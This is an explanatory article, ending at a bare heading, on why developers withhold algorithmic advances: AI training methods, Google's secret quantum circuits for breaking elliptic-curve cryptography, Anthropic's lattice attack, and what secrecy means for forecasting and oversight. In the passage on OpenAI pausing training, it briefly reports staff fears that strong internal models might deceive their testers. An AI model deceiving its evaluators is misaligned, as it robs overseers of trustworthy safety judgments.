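# Secrecy in the development of powerful algorithms: why results go unpublished, and what that does to forecasting and governance

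## What it means for an algorithmic advance to be secret

An algorithm is a step-by-step method of computing something. An algorithmic advance is a new method that achieves a result with less computation, or achieves one that was not feasible before. Researchers publish many such advances and keep others secret. A company may withhold a more efficient way of training AI systems, and a company, an agency or a single mathematician may withhold a way of breaking encryption. This secrecy affects people who never see the methods, because forecasts of AI progress, rules for AI developers and decisions about which encryption to trust all depend on assumptions about what methods exist.

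A withheld method is one whose holder does not publish the working details, whether or not outsiders know that it exists. A company might, for example, learn to train a language model for a third of the usual cost, use the method in its next product and tell nobody. Competitors would carry on as before, and officials would not know there was a method to ask about. Google also withheld a method, but it told the public that the method existed. On 31 March 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced that Google had worked out two quantum circuits, meaning sequences of operations for a quantum computer, that could break a common kind of encryption with about a twentieth of the hardware that earlier estimates called for. Instead of the circuits, Google published a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof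 that a statement is true that reveals nothing else about why it is true. A bank's head of security could therefore start responding to the advance that same afternoon, without having seen the circuits.

### Five things a holder can disclose

The holder of an algorithmic advance can disclose five things separately: that the advance exists, what it achieves, how it works, the working code or model, and who holds it.

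Knowing that an algorithm exists can help rivals even if its details stay secret. A team that has worked on a problem for a year without success cannot tell whether the problem is impossible or merely hard until it learns that somebody has solved it. For this reason, the quantum-computing researcher Scott Aaronson doubted that Google's caution in withholding its circuit would help much. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he wrote that once other groups know a smaller circuit exists, it might not take them long to find it. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization* later reported such a rediscovery.

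Knowing what a result achieves lets outsiders plan. The operator of a cryptocurrency needs to know how big a quantum computer an attack requires, but doesn't need the circuit. People who know only that a result exists have reason to fear it but can't judge how serious the threat is. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that word of an unspecified cryptographic breakthrough spread for days in late November 2026 before the AI developer Anthropic published the result behind it, and that some experts blamed the lack of information for panic online and in boardrooms.

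Specialists need an explanation of how a method works to check, improve or copy it. Working code or a trained model saves them the work of copying it, which for an AI method can take months of engineering and a lot of hardware. A developer can release one without the other. In November, Anthropic published papers and proofs about lattices (a family of mathematical problems explained below) but did not release the Claude models that found the results, as the company said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). Outside cryptographers can therefore study the algorithm but cannot use those models to investigate further questions.

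The name of whoever holds a secret algorithm matters mainly to governments and competitors, because a regulator can question a company only if it knows which company has the algorithm. Discoverers have often wanted their name attached to a result while hiding everything else about it. A reader of Aaronson's blog recalled that in the late 1600s Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram and decoded it two years later.

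| | Google's circuits, March 2026 | Anthropic's lattice algorithm, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Public | Public |
| What it achieves | Public, with a zero-knowledge proof | Public |
| How it works | Withheld | Public, with mathematical proofs |
| Working code or model | Withheld | Models that found it unreleased |
| Who holds it | Public | Public |

An advance can fall anywhere between public and withheld. Anthropic gave drafts to a group of outside cryptographers and to the US government before it published, and Google also consulted the US government before its announcement. For some weeks, then, a few specialists could read the lattice result while it remained secret from most of the world. Calling an advance secret is therefore not very informative without specifying which of the five things is missing and who lacks it.

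### Methods for building AI, and dual-use results

The problem of secrecy is currently sharpest for two kinds of advance. The first is methods for building AI. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, gives well-known examples: the move from an older network design called the LSTM to the Transformer, which current language models use, and the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Less famous examples include better filtering of training data and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model, BERT, with about 3% of the training computation.

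According to the essay, most of the recent gains probably come from better data, which would make the usual phrase "algorithmic progress" a misnomer. If so, a company's most valuable secret may be a method for cleaning or generating text, which people wouldn't normally list as an algorithm. Such a method still fits the definition above, because it achieves the same result with less computation.

The other sort is a dual-use result, which helps both those who protect a system and those who attack it. Attacks on encryption are the clearest case. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Neither affected any system in use, so attackers gained little from reading about them, while people choosing future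 standards learned something they needed. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought it a good moment for a powerful new way of testing candidate replacements, because the world is already replacing its public-key encryption.

The two kinds of secret harm different people. If a company hides a better way to train models, its rivals spend more than they need to, but nobody has a flaw to fix. If it hides an attack on encryption, everyone who relies on that encryption stays exposed to the next person who finds the attack, and cannot start on a replacement. A better training method may also produce a model that finds attacks, so one secret can lead to others.

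### Silence that is not secrecy

An outsider who sees no publication has learned only that there is no publication. Several quite different situations look like this from outside.

An advance may be secret only because its holder is waiting to publish it. In coordinated disclosure, a long-standing practice in computer security, the finder of a weakness tells those who can repair it before telling the public, and usually sets a date after which the details will be published. Anthropic showed its lattice findings to several cryptographers in November and published them on November 30, according to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026). Until then the method was secret in practice, but Anthropic meant the secrecy to be temporary.

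There may also be no result to publish, because nobody has looked for one. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break encryption. A researcher who obeys that instruction has no result to hide. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* adds that the company reportedly moved its existing research on the subject to a "need to know" basis, which is secrecy in the ordinary sense. OpenAI has not confirmed the report. Neglect is usually less deliberate, as when a question falls out of fashion or the one person who could answer it works on something else.

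Some results go unpublished because writing papers is slow. A fair test for secrecy is whether the researcher would explain the idea to a competent colleague who asked. Forecasters and regulators rarely get the chance to ask, so they find it hard to tell an unwritten result from a hidden one.

### Training compute and effective compute

The gain from a method for building AI has a standard unit. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out in order to train a model. Effective compute adjusts that number for the quality of the method:

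effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

With a method 3 times as efficient as the old one, a developer can use 10²⁵ operations to produce a model as capable as one that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations with the old method.

Outsiders can estimate training compute to some extent, because large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity that are hard to hide completely. The efficiency gain leaves no such physical evidence, so an observer who correctly estimates the hardware but doesn't know about the new method will put effective compute at a third of its true value.

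The formula simplifies by treating the gain as one fixed number. The Epoch AI essay reports an experiment that compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM at different scales. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. So some methods mainly help those who already have a lot of hardware. A small laboratory that found such a method might test it at small scale, measure a modest gain and not realize how much more it would help at larger scale. There is also no firm figure for how fast efficiency improves overall. The published estimates collected in the essay range from about 1.1 times to 300 times a year, partly because developers often do not disclose how much compute they used.

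### Public-key cryptography and its three families

Traditional encryption requires two people to share a secret key before they can talk privately. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement. Each user has a public key, which anybody may see, and a private key. Anybody can lock a message with the public key, and only the owner of the private key can open it. To make a digital signature, the owner signs with the private key, and anybody can check the signature with the public one. Browsers, banks and messaging apps use these techniques constantly, mostly to agree on a shared key, which they then use to encrypt data with a faster cipher such as AES.

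A calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo links the two keys. Three families of such calculation matter here.

RSA, the oldest of them, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering the primes from their product takes far too long if the numbers have hundreds of digits.

Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve that can be added together by a fixed rule. Adding a point P to itself k times gives another point, Q. Anyone who knows P and k can compute Q quickly. Finding k from P and Q alone is called the discrete logarithm problem. Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies depend on this problem being hard, and Google's circuits are designed to solve it.

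Lattice cryptography relies on regular grids of points. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) gives a small example, the lattice of all points one can reach by adding and subtracting copies of the two steps [3, 2] and [1, 4]. Subtracting the second step from the first gives [2, −2], which is shorter than either. Finding a short step like that is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it in a grid with hundreds of dimensions, described by long and awkward steps.

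A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, because an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 efficiently solves the problems underlying both. No existing machine comes close. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) that the largest number a quantum computer had factored "without cheating" was 15. The threat is still a reason to worry now, because someone can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when a large enough machine arrives.

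The main replacement is lattice-based cryptography, a type of post-quantum cryptography, which consists of encryption and signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two lattice standards in 2024, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. By October 2025, post-quantum encryption protected more than half of the human web traffic that Cloudflare handled. It requires sending more data. In *Prepping for post-quantum*, Patton and Schwabe (2025) put a key exchange with a common version of ML-KEM at 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for elliptic curves. To keep the amount of data even that small, both standards use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. Unstructured lattices are slower but give an attacker less regularity to exploit. Anthropic's November algorithm applies to structured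 lattices.

### Asymptotic results and practical attacks

Mathematicians often judge an algorithm by how the computing resources it needs grow as the input becomes very large. Such a result is called asymptotic, and it may not apply to inputs of practical size.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the best known attack on a scheme takes 2ⁿ steps, where n measures the size of the key, and a new attack takes n²⁰. The new attack is asymptotically much better, since 2ⁿ eventually outgrows any fixed power of n. At n = 200, the old attack already takes more than a hundred trillion times as many steps as the new one. But if everybody uses keys with n = 100, the old attack takes about 10³⁰ steps and the new one 10⁴⁰, so an attacker who switched to the new method would need billions of times as many steps.

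Anthropic's lattice algorithm, for example, beats earlier methods only at key sizes far above those in use. Using it against the actual standards would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, according to outside reviewers cited by The Tech Portal. Google's circuits are close to the reverse case. They follow Shor's algorithm, so they leave the asymptotic scaling unchanged, but they reduce the resources needed to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, the size that cryptocurrencies use. Google estimates that the attack would take a few minutes on a machine that nobody has built, with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic hardware units of a quantum computer.

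A headline about "broken" encryption could refer to either of these, or to somebody reading real messages today. Knodel makes the point with P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Even if someone proved that the answer is yes, cryptographers would still ask how efficiently the problems could be solved. The amount of computation an attack needs also changes after the first announcement. The reviewers of the lattice algorithm expect others to improve it soon, but they do not know whether any improvement will enable it to break the standards themselves.

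## Why a developer keeps an advance private

A developer that keeps a better method private denies its researchers the credit they want and loses the improvements that outsiders often make to published work. The usual reasons for withholding a method anyway are commercial advantage, rivalry between countries, fear of misuse and government pressure. Many results also stay unpublished because nobody finished the paper or because it would embarrass the company.

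### The commercial value of a lead

A developer has a commercial reason to keep a method secret when it saves money or improves a product, rivals could copy it after reading how it works, and no law would stop them.

Patents are meant to deal with that last problem by giving an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention. But they don't suit training methods well. American and European law restrict patents on pure mathematics, so many algorithms don't qualify. A company that did get a patent would struggle to enforce it, because rivals train their models in their own data centres, where outsiders can't see which method they use.

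When Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed American industrial laboratories in 1994, firms in most manufacturing industries relied more on secrecy and on being first to market than on patents. Among other drawbacks, the firms said that patents disclose information and are easy to invent around, which is also true of patents on AI methods.

Economics offers a respectable defence of this kind of secrecy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), traces it to Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. If rivals can freely copy a firm's ideas, the firm may earn too little from them to pay for the research. But Bostrom points out that secrecy makes researchers in different organisations duplicate each other's work, and that an inventor can profit even from an idea that everybody knows. A mining company that finds a way to reach its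 own difficult ore gains from the technique even if other mines copy it. An AI company with a lot of hardware similarly gains when somebody finds a more efficient way to use hardware. Bostrom found no general answer to whether a rule in favour of openness would speed up research or slow it down.

For a single company the decision is simpler. It should withhold a method if

value of the lead per month × extra months of lead from secrecy > gains from publishing

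Suppose that sole use of a method is worth $4 million a month to a company, and that its rivals would find the method by themselves after nine months. The lead is then worth $36 million. Publishing at once would bring $10 million in easier recruitment, $5 million in reputation and $8 million in improvements by outsiders, a total of $23 million. Secrecy would be worth more if rivals could use the published method immediately, but they need time to put it to work. If that takes four months, the company keeps $16 million of its lead even after it publishes. Publishing is then worth $39 million, slightly more than secrecy.

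| Choice (invented figures) | Months of lead | Value of lead | Gains from publishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 4 | $16m | $23m | $39m |
| Publish after six months | 9 | $36m | $11.5m | $47.5m |
| Never publish | 9 | $36m | none | $36m |

The middle row assumes that a late paper brings half the gains of a prompt one. Publishing late does not shorten the company's lead, because rivals would find the method themselves in month nine, and copying it from the paper would take them until month ten. The nine months are the hardest figure to estimate, since an employee who changes jobs can end the lead suddenly.

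If the lead is worth $40 million a month instead of $4 million, nine months of it are worth $360 million, far more than the $23 million in recruits and goodwill that publishing would bring. A growing market for AI products should therefore make companies publish less, even if their staff's views on openness stay the same.

Recruitment is probably the largest gain from publishing. Bostrom observed that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, and that the most talented young ones have the most to gain from showing what they can do. Hiring at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offers some evidence of how much this matters. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the data company Zeki on research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, Africa and the Middle East. DeepMind made 49% of those hires in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three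 years later. Zeki's founder said that the decline coincided with tighter publication rules.

Current and former staff gave Nolan other explanations for the departures, including rivals' cash offers, low morale and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public. In the past year 39% of those who left went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which disclose little about how they build their best models. This is also evidence against limits on publication being the main cause. A company probably loses few recruits by being secretive when the other employers that pay well are secretive too.

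### How AI companies stopped publishing their methods

For about a decade, large technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could go on publishing. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, describes how the results flowed back to universities and competitors. Google's paper on the Transformer, *Attention Is All You Need*, helped OpenAI build its GPT models. Even then, up to about 2022, papers on large language models usually gave the network's design and training settings, but the companies often kept the code, the data and the finished model private.

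After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a lead in AI methods became worth far more money. The company's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told an interviewer that the company had been wrong to share its research so widely, because AI would eventually become too powerful to give away.

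Google changed course in the same year. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which cites the Washington Post, its researchers could now publish AI papers only after Google had the chance to use the findings in its products. Managers worried, among other things, that Google's own papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. This rule is strong evidence of a commercial motive, because using a method in a product first reduces what Google loses by publishing it but doesn't make a dangerous method safer to publish.

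Albergotti reports that by early 2024 leading companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers altogether. When he asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but withhold its findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta, the exception, still published its research and released its language models for almost anyone to use.

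In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research. Both accounts can be true, because a six-month delay preserves most of a commercial lead and still lets the researchers publish. The same delay would do little about a danger that lasts for years.

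At the end of 2025, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), presented a study that found the industry was withholding key information. HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, dataset size or training time of several of their largest systems.

In 2024 Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford, told Albergotti that big technology companies were still publishing a lot of AI research, but that their papers were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. Counting papers would therefore miss most of this change.

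### Guarding methods from a rival country

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a well-known case for treating AI methods as national secrets in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that better algorithms make training about 3.2 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is equivalent to having 10 times as much hardware, and a four-year lead to having 100 times as much. He thought American export controls on chips might triple the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories. He argued that the United States was accepting large costs to impose those controls while leaking methods worth about as much as the advantage the controls gave it.

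Besides that estimate, the conclusion depends on American companies being well ahead and Chinese developers being unable to find the same methods soon. Aschenbrenner thought Chinese developers would get stuck, because developers everywhere were running out of text to train on and further progress required new techniques that American companies were inventing. He also thought the lead would improve safety, because the leading country could take care over very powerful systems if it was one or two years ahead, but not if it was only one or two months ahead.

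Several of these premises are doubtful. The lowest published estimates put the yearly efficiency gain at about 1.1 times, and at that rate a four-year lead is worth less than a 50% increase in hardware. Chinese researchers also depend less on American papers than the argument implies. Stanford HAI counts 41 Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in AI in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, although this count excludes unpublished work. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputed the timetable behind the urgency, under which artificial general intelligence (AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people) could arrive by 2027. If it arrives much later, today's secrets will have spread long before they could give anyone a decisive advantage.

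Aschenbrenner argued that tight security is worth slower research, because a country does better with nine-tenths of its speed and its secrets intact than at full speed with everything stolen. But no single company wants to accept the delay, since its domestic competitors would overtake it. He warned those who thought American companies could leak secrets and still stay ahead that China might build computing centres faster. He also thought such secrets could be kept, since quantitative trading firms keep theirs, even though people in the industry told him that an hour's conversation could wipe out their firm's advantage.

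Nuclear physics offers a historical precedent for keeping an advance private. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish their work on fission, and Niels Bohr objected that secrecy must never enter physics. Enrico Fermi then found that graphite could work in a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish the measurement. German physicists measured graphite themselves, got a misleading result from impure samples, and turned to heavy water. The episode shows that withholding a single number can matter, but also that luck may play a large part, because the Germans would have got the same number as Fermi from a purer sample.

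The leading companies of 2024 seem to have kept their advances private mainly because of competitors. By Aschenbrenner's account, they had stopped publishing their advances but did almost no background checks, let thousands of people see their most important secrets, and stored things on services that were easy to hack. A company motivated by national rivalry would have spent money on protecting its methods from spies, even where that slowed its work. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of the forecasts, Dubach finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response that Aschenbrenner expected.

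### Why openness can intensify a race

Bostrom had already explored the idea that a lead gives a developer time to work on safety, without referring to any particular country. He defined openness as publishing algorithms and scientific ideas freely and releasing the code as soon as possible. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in hardware and data, so more of them end up close to the leader.

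A developer in a close race has less room for caution. Bostrom imagines that making a very advanced AI controllable takes six months of extra work after everything else is ready. A developer two years ahead could do that work and keep its lead, but one only a month ahead would be overtaken by somebody less careful. A developer would also need a comfortable lead to choose a safe version of a system that ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

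The number of competitors also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has an independent 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards. The chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three developers near the front and 79% with fifteen.

Bostrom also gave reasons for openness. It makes one small group less likely to capture the benefits of advanced AI, which OpenAI's founders said they wanted to prevent. Outside researchers can correct developers' optimism about their own systems. He thought this would help safety work more than performance work, because a developer quickly finds out whether its system performs well but may not find out whether it is safe. Competitors also have less reason to rush if they expect to share in the benefits whoever wins.

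His conclusion depends on timing and on what a developer discloses. Methods developed long before AI becomes dangerous would spread anyway, so publishing them early does little harm. But a developer that plans to close up later can't offer its current openness as a promise to keep sharing, as OpenAI's history shows. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good as long as it didn't reveal too much else. His argument therefore supports withholding some methods late in a race, but not safety research, and withholding helps only if the leader uses its lead to slow down.

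### Fear of misuse

A developer may also keep a result private because it expects someone to use it to do harm. This is a good reason only if publication would give attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere, publication would help attackers more than it helps defenders, and secrecy would delay attackers long enough to matter. All three conditions can be tested against the case of Google's withheld circuits.

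Anthropic cited the risk of misuse in April 2026, when it announced its model Claude Mythos and offered it only to a small group of partner companies. Its security team had found that Mythos could discover and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The partners were to use the model to repair their own software before attackers had anything similar. Giving access first to the people best placed to reduce the danger is roughly what one would expect of a developer worried about misuse.

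Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit access to Mythos. A Bloomberg report retold in iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики* notes that Mythos was expensive to run and that Anthropic could barely meet demand for its existing products. Limited access also makes it harder for Chinese companies to train cheaper models on Mythos's answers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expected companies to keep their best models private because of a combination of computing limits, economics, competition and safety.

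A company that withholds a finished model loses sales and may lose customers to a competitor, so it has a financial reason to release the model unless the danger is real or the model is too expensive to serve. Withholding a training method, however, usually benefits the company. The claim that safety requires secrecy is therefore easier to believe about a model than about a method.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI said it had paused training of some systems and delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, according to Inc. Russia. The same article describes an Axios investigation in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that the strongest internal models could be released safely. They feared, in part, that the models might deceive the people testing them. Anthropic replied that keeping a model from the public does not make it safe, because the risks remain while the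 company uses it internally.

### Pressure from law and government

Governments can ask developers to keep a result private or force them to. In the United States, a secrecy order can stop an inventor from publishing a patent application. Google and Anthropic both consulted the US government before announcing their cryptographic results, but neither said it had been ordered to withhold anything. Outsiders would struggle to detect compulsion, because a person under a secrecy order may be unable to talk about it.

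A company may also keep quiet about its capabilities for fear that a government will take it over, though this fear probably doesn't drive the leading companies now. Bostrom pointed out that openness about what AI can do makes it easier for a state to see when to take over a leading project, whereas publishing the science and the code spreads the ability to build AI too widely for any government to seize all of it. A company that feared nationalisation would therefore have reason to publish its methods and play down its capabilities. Leading companies do nearly the reverse, advertising what their models can do and hiding how they built them.

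The risk of lawsuits is another reason to keep details private. A detailed account of a model's training data could help an author or publisher sue over copyright. This risk would explain secrecy about data sources, but it has little bearing on whether a developer publishes a network's design.

### Unfinished work and unpublished safety research

Most unpublished results probably stay that way for practical rather than strategic reasons. A researcher tries something, gets a small improvement and moves on, because a paper would take weeks and the next model is due. Companies also drop good ideas they have no use for. Albergotti gives the example of RISC, a simpler kind of computer processor that IBM conceived in 1975 and set aside because it had no business purpose for it. Researchers at Berkeley heard about it five years later and developed it with government money, and RISC processors now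 run in nearly every smartphone.

Avoiding embarrassment is a less excusable reason to keep a result private. Nolan recounts a Financial Times report that DeepMind's new review made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in the company's products. A study showing that a model misbehaves may help everyone who builds similar models, but it also gives journalists a negative story about the one company that published it.

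Some safety research does stay inside the companies. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that much of its safety work was unpublished. His account is evidence that the work exists but does little to explain why it was unpublished. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from leading AI companies and universities. The companies' papers increasingly concentrated on what happens before a model's release, such as testing it and making it behave as intended. But a survey of published papers can't show even whether companies are hiding what they learn from models in use or not studying the question much.

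Much of the missing safety work has innocent explanations. Busy teams don't always write up their results, and many of those results are minor or apply only to one company's systems. A paper on how to get around a model's safeguards could help people who want to do so. Safety research can also be hard to separate from capabilities research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, began largely as a way to make AI do what people want. It then helped turn language models into products that millions of people would pay for. A company that promises to publish its safety research and withhold its capabilities research has to decide which category such a method belongs in.

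Whatever the reason for secrecy, outside researchers repeat work that a company has already done, and a competitor may release a powerful model without a safeguard that somebody else has already invented.

### Telling the motives apart

Outsiders usually can't tell why a company kept a method private. They see only that the method is missing and any explanation the company gives, and the company has good reason to say it is protecting the public rather than its profit margins. Both may be true. A more efficient way to train models is worth money, could help a rival country, and would make dangerous models cheaper to build. Any one of these concerns would lead a manager to withhold the method, so the decision doesn't reveal which of them mattered.

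Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to let independent assessors work inside the companies and publish their findings, but an argument over the terms followed in October. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what the assessors could publish. They worried that assessors might carry trade secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to bar assessors from working at two companies at once, which would help protect secrets from competitors but would not keep dangerous information from terrorists.

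The information a company regards as its property can be the same information an assessor needs to judge a risk. A new training technique might give a model its commercial advantage and also make it behave dangerously. According to a person who knew of past dealings with the companies, this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. A contract that Reuters saw could bar assessors from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

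Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Readers can therefore learn that a report has major redactions, but they must rely on the company's explanation for them.

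## Google's withheld elliptic-curve circuits and the proof that they exist

Outsiders can rarely check a company's claim that it withheld a result to protect the public. Google's elliptic-curve circuits are an exception, because Google explained its reasons at length and another researcher published equivalent circuits about two months later. Anyone can now compare those reasons with what happened.

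### The argument from misuse

Fear of misuse is a good reason for secrecy only if the details would help attackers more than defenders and withholding them would delay attackers significantly. Google published its claim without the details, so its case also depends on defenders being able to act on the claim alone. If defenders need the details to fix their systems, secrecy leaves them exposed for longer.

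Whether the details favour attackers depends on the field. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) wrote that researchers should ask whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, and whether they could use it if they had it. Researchers should also ask whether defenders would have known of the danger anyway, whether a fix exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it.

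Publishing is usually the better choice for software flaws, because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet, and attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw by themselves. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. Some dangers have hardly any defence. In the 1960s, publishing centrifuge designs for enriching uranium would have helped a country build a bomb but would not have helped anyone build a shelter.

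Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and critics objected with arguments borrowed from software security. They replied that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which are on average harder to fix than software. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases. But they considered only the effects on security, not the other benefits of open science.

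Elliptic-curve cryptography partly resembles both the software flaw and the lock. Post-quantum schemes are ready to replace it, but installing them everywhere takes years. A better circuit for breaking elliptic curves is of little use to someone designing a post-quantum signature, and defenders mainly need to know how much time they have.

### Google's estimates and its reasons

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, described two circuits for attacking secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected qubit made of hundreds of physical ones. A Toffoli gate is an elementary operation that is slow on a quantum computer, so the number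 of them largely determines how long an attack takes. Earlier designs kept either the qubit count or the gate count low, but not both. The design with the fewest gates used about 200 million and needed more than twice as many qubits as the new circuits, while the one with the fewest qubits used about 1,100 and needed more than 100 billion gates.

Google's circuits would take 18 to 23 minutes to run on a machine with just under 500,000 physical qubits. An attacker could do half the work before choosing a target, and the faster circuit would then need about nine minutes to finish. Bitcoin records a new block of transactions every ten minutes on average, but at irregular intervals, so a thief could sometimes redirect a payment that was still waiting to be recorded. Google estimates the chance of success at roughly 41%, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Google Quantum AI Achieves 10x Reduction in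 Resources to Break Bitcoin’s Cryptography*.

Google's team had previously published such circuits in full, including its best ones for attacking RSA. Babbush and colleagues withheld the elliptic-curve circuits because they feared that hostile groups would use a detailed design. Under coordinated disclosure, people who find a software flaw normally give the company a few months to write a patch. Babbush and colleagues pointed out that the wait is often longer for flaws in hardware or technical standards, and argued that elliptic-curve cryptography is at least as hard to fix.

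They also thought saying nothing would be dangerous, because people who overestimate the cost of an attack may put off replacing their cryptography. But an estimate without evidence could also do damage, because a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence and an unsupported scare can hurt it even without a quantum computer. Google used the zero-knowledge proof to support the estimate without revealing the design. Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to do the same, though their announcement set no date for releasing the circuits.

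### What the proof established

The proof concerns point addition, which combines two points on the curve to give a third. This operation accounts for most of the attack's computation, and the attack performs it 28 times. A quantum computer would do the addition for many points at once, but an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate Google's circuits on one case at a time, so Google could test them without a quantum computer.

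1. Google wrote a checking program and published it. The program takes a circuit as its secret input.
2. The program computes a fingerprint of the circuit, a short string that would change if anyone altered the circuit, and makes it public. The fingerprint ties Google to one particular circuit.
3. The program generates 9,024 test cases from the circuit itself, by a procedure that scrambles its input thoroughly. Google could not simply choose cases that its circuit got right, since any change to the circuit would produce new ones.
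4. The program runs the circuit on every test case, checks the answers and counts the qubits and gates.
5. If an answer is wrong or the circuit exceeds the stated limits, the program stops with an error. The limits were 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates for one circuit, and 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates for the other.
6. A second piece of software, called a zero-knowledge virtual machine, produces a short proof that the program ran to the end without an error. Anyone can check this proof. It reveals the fingerprint and the limits but not the circuit.

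The tests covered only a sample of possible inputs, but a large enough one. If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be less than

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 1 in 2¹³⁰

An attacker can tolerate the remaining errors, because a circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs makes the whole attack fail at most 1% of the time.

Google also published the formula that turns the cost of one addition into the cost of the attack. Each addition needs about 197,000 further gates to look up stored points, so the circuit with fewer qubits gives

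28 × (2,700,000 + 197,000) ≈ 81 million gates

which is within the 90 million that Google announced. The proof did not cover these other parts of the attack, which are standard. It also did not cover the figure of 500,000 physical qubits, which depends on assumptions about the speed and error rate of future hardware. Someone who accepted the proof completely could still doubt that figure.

### A forged proof

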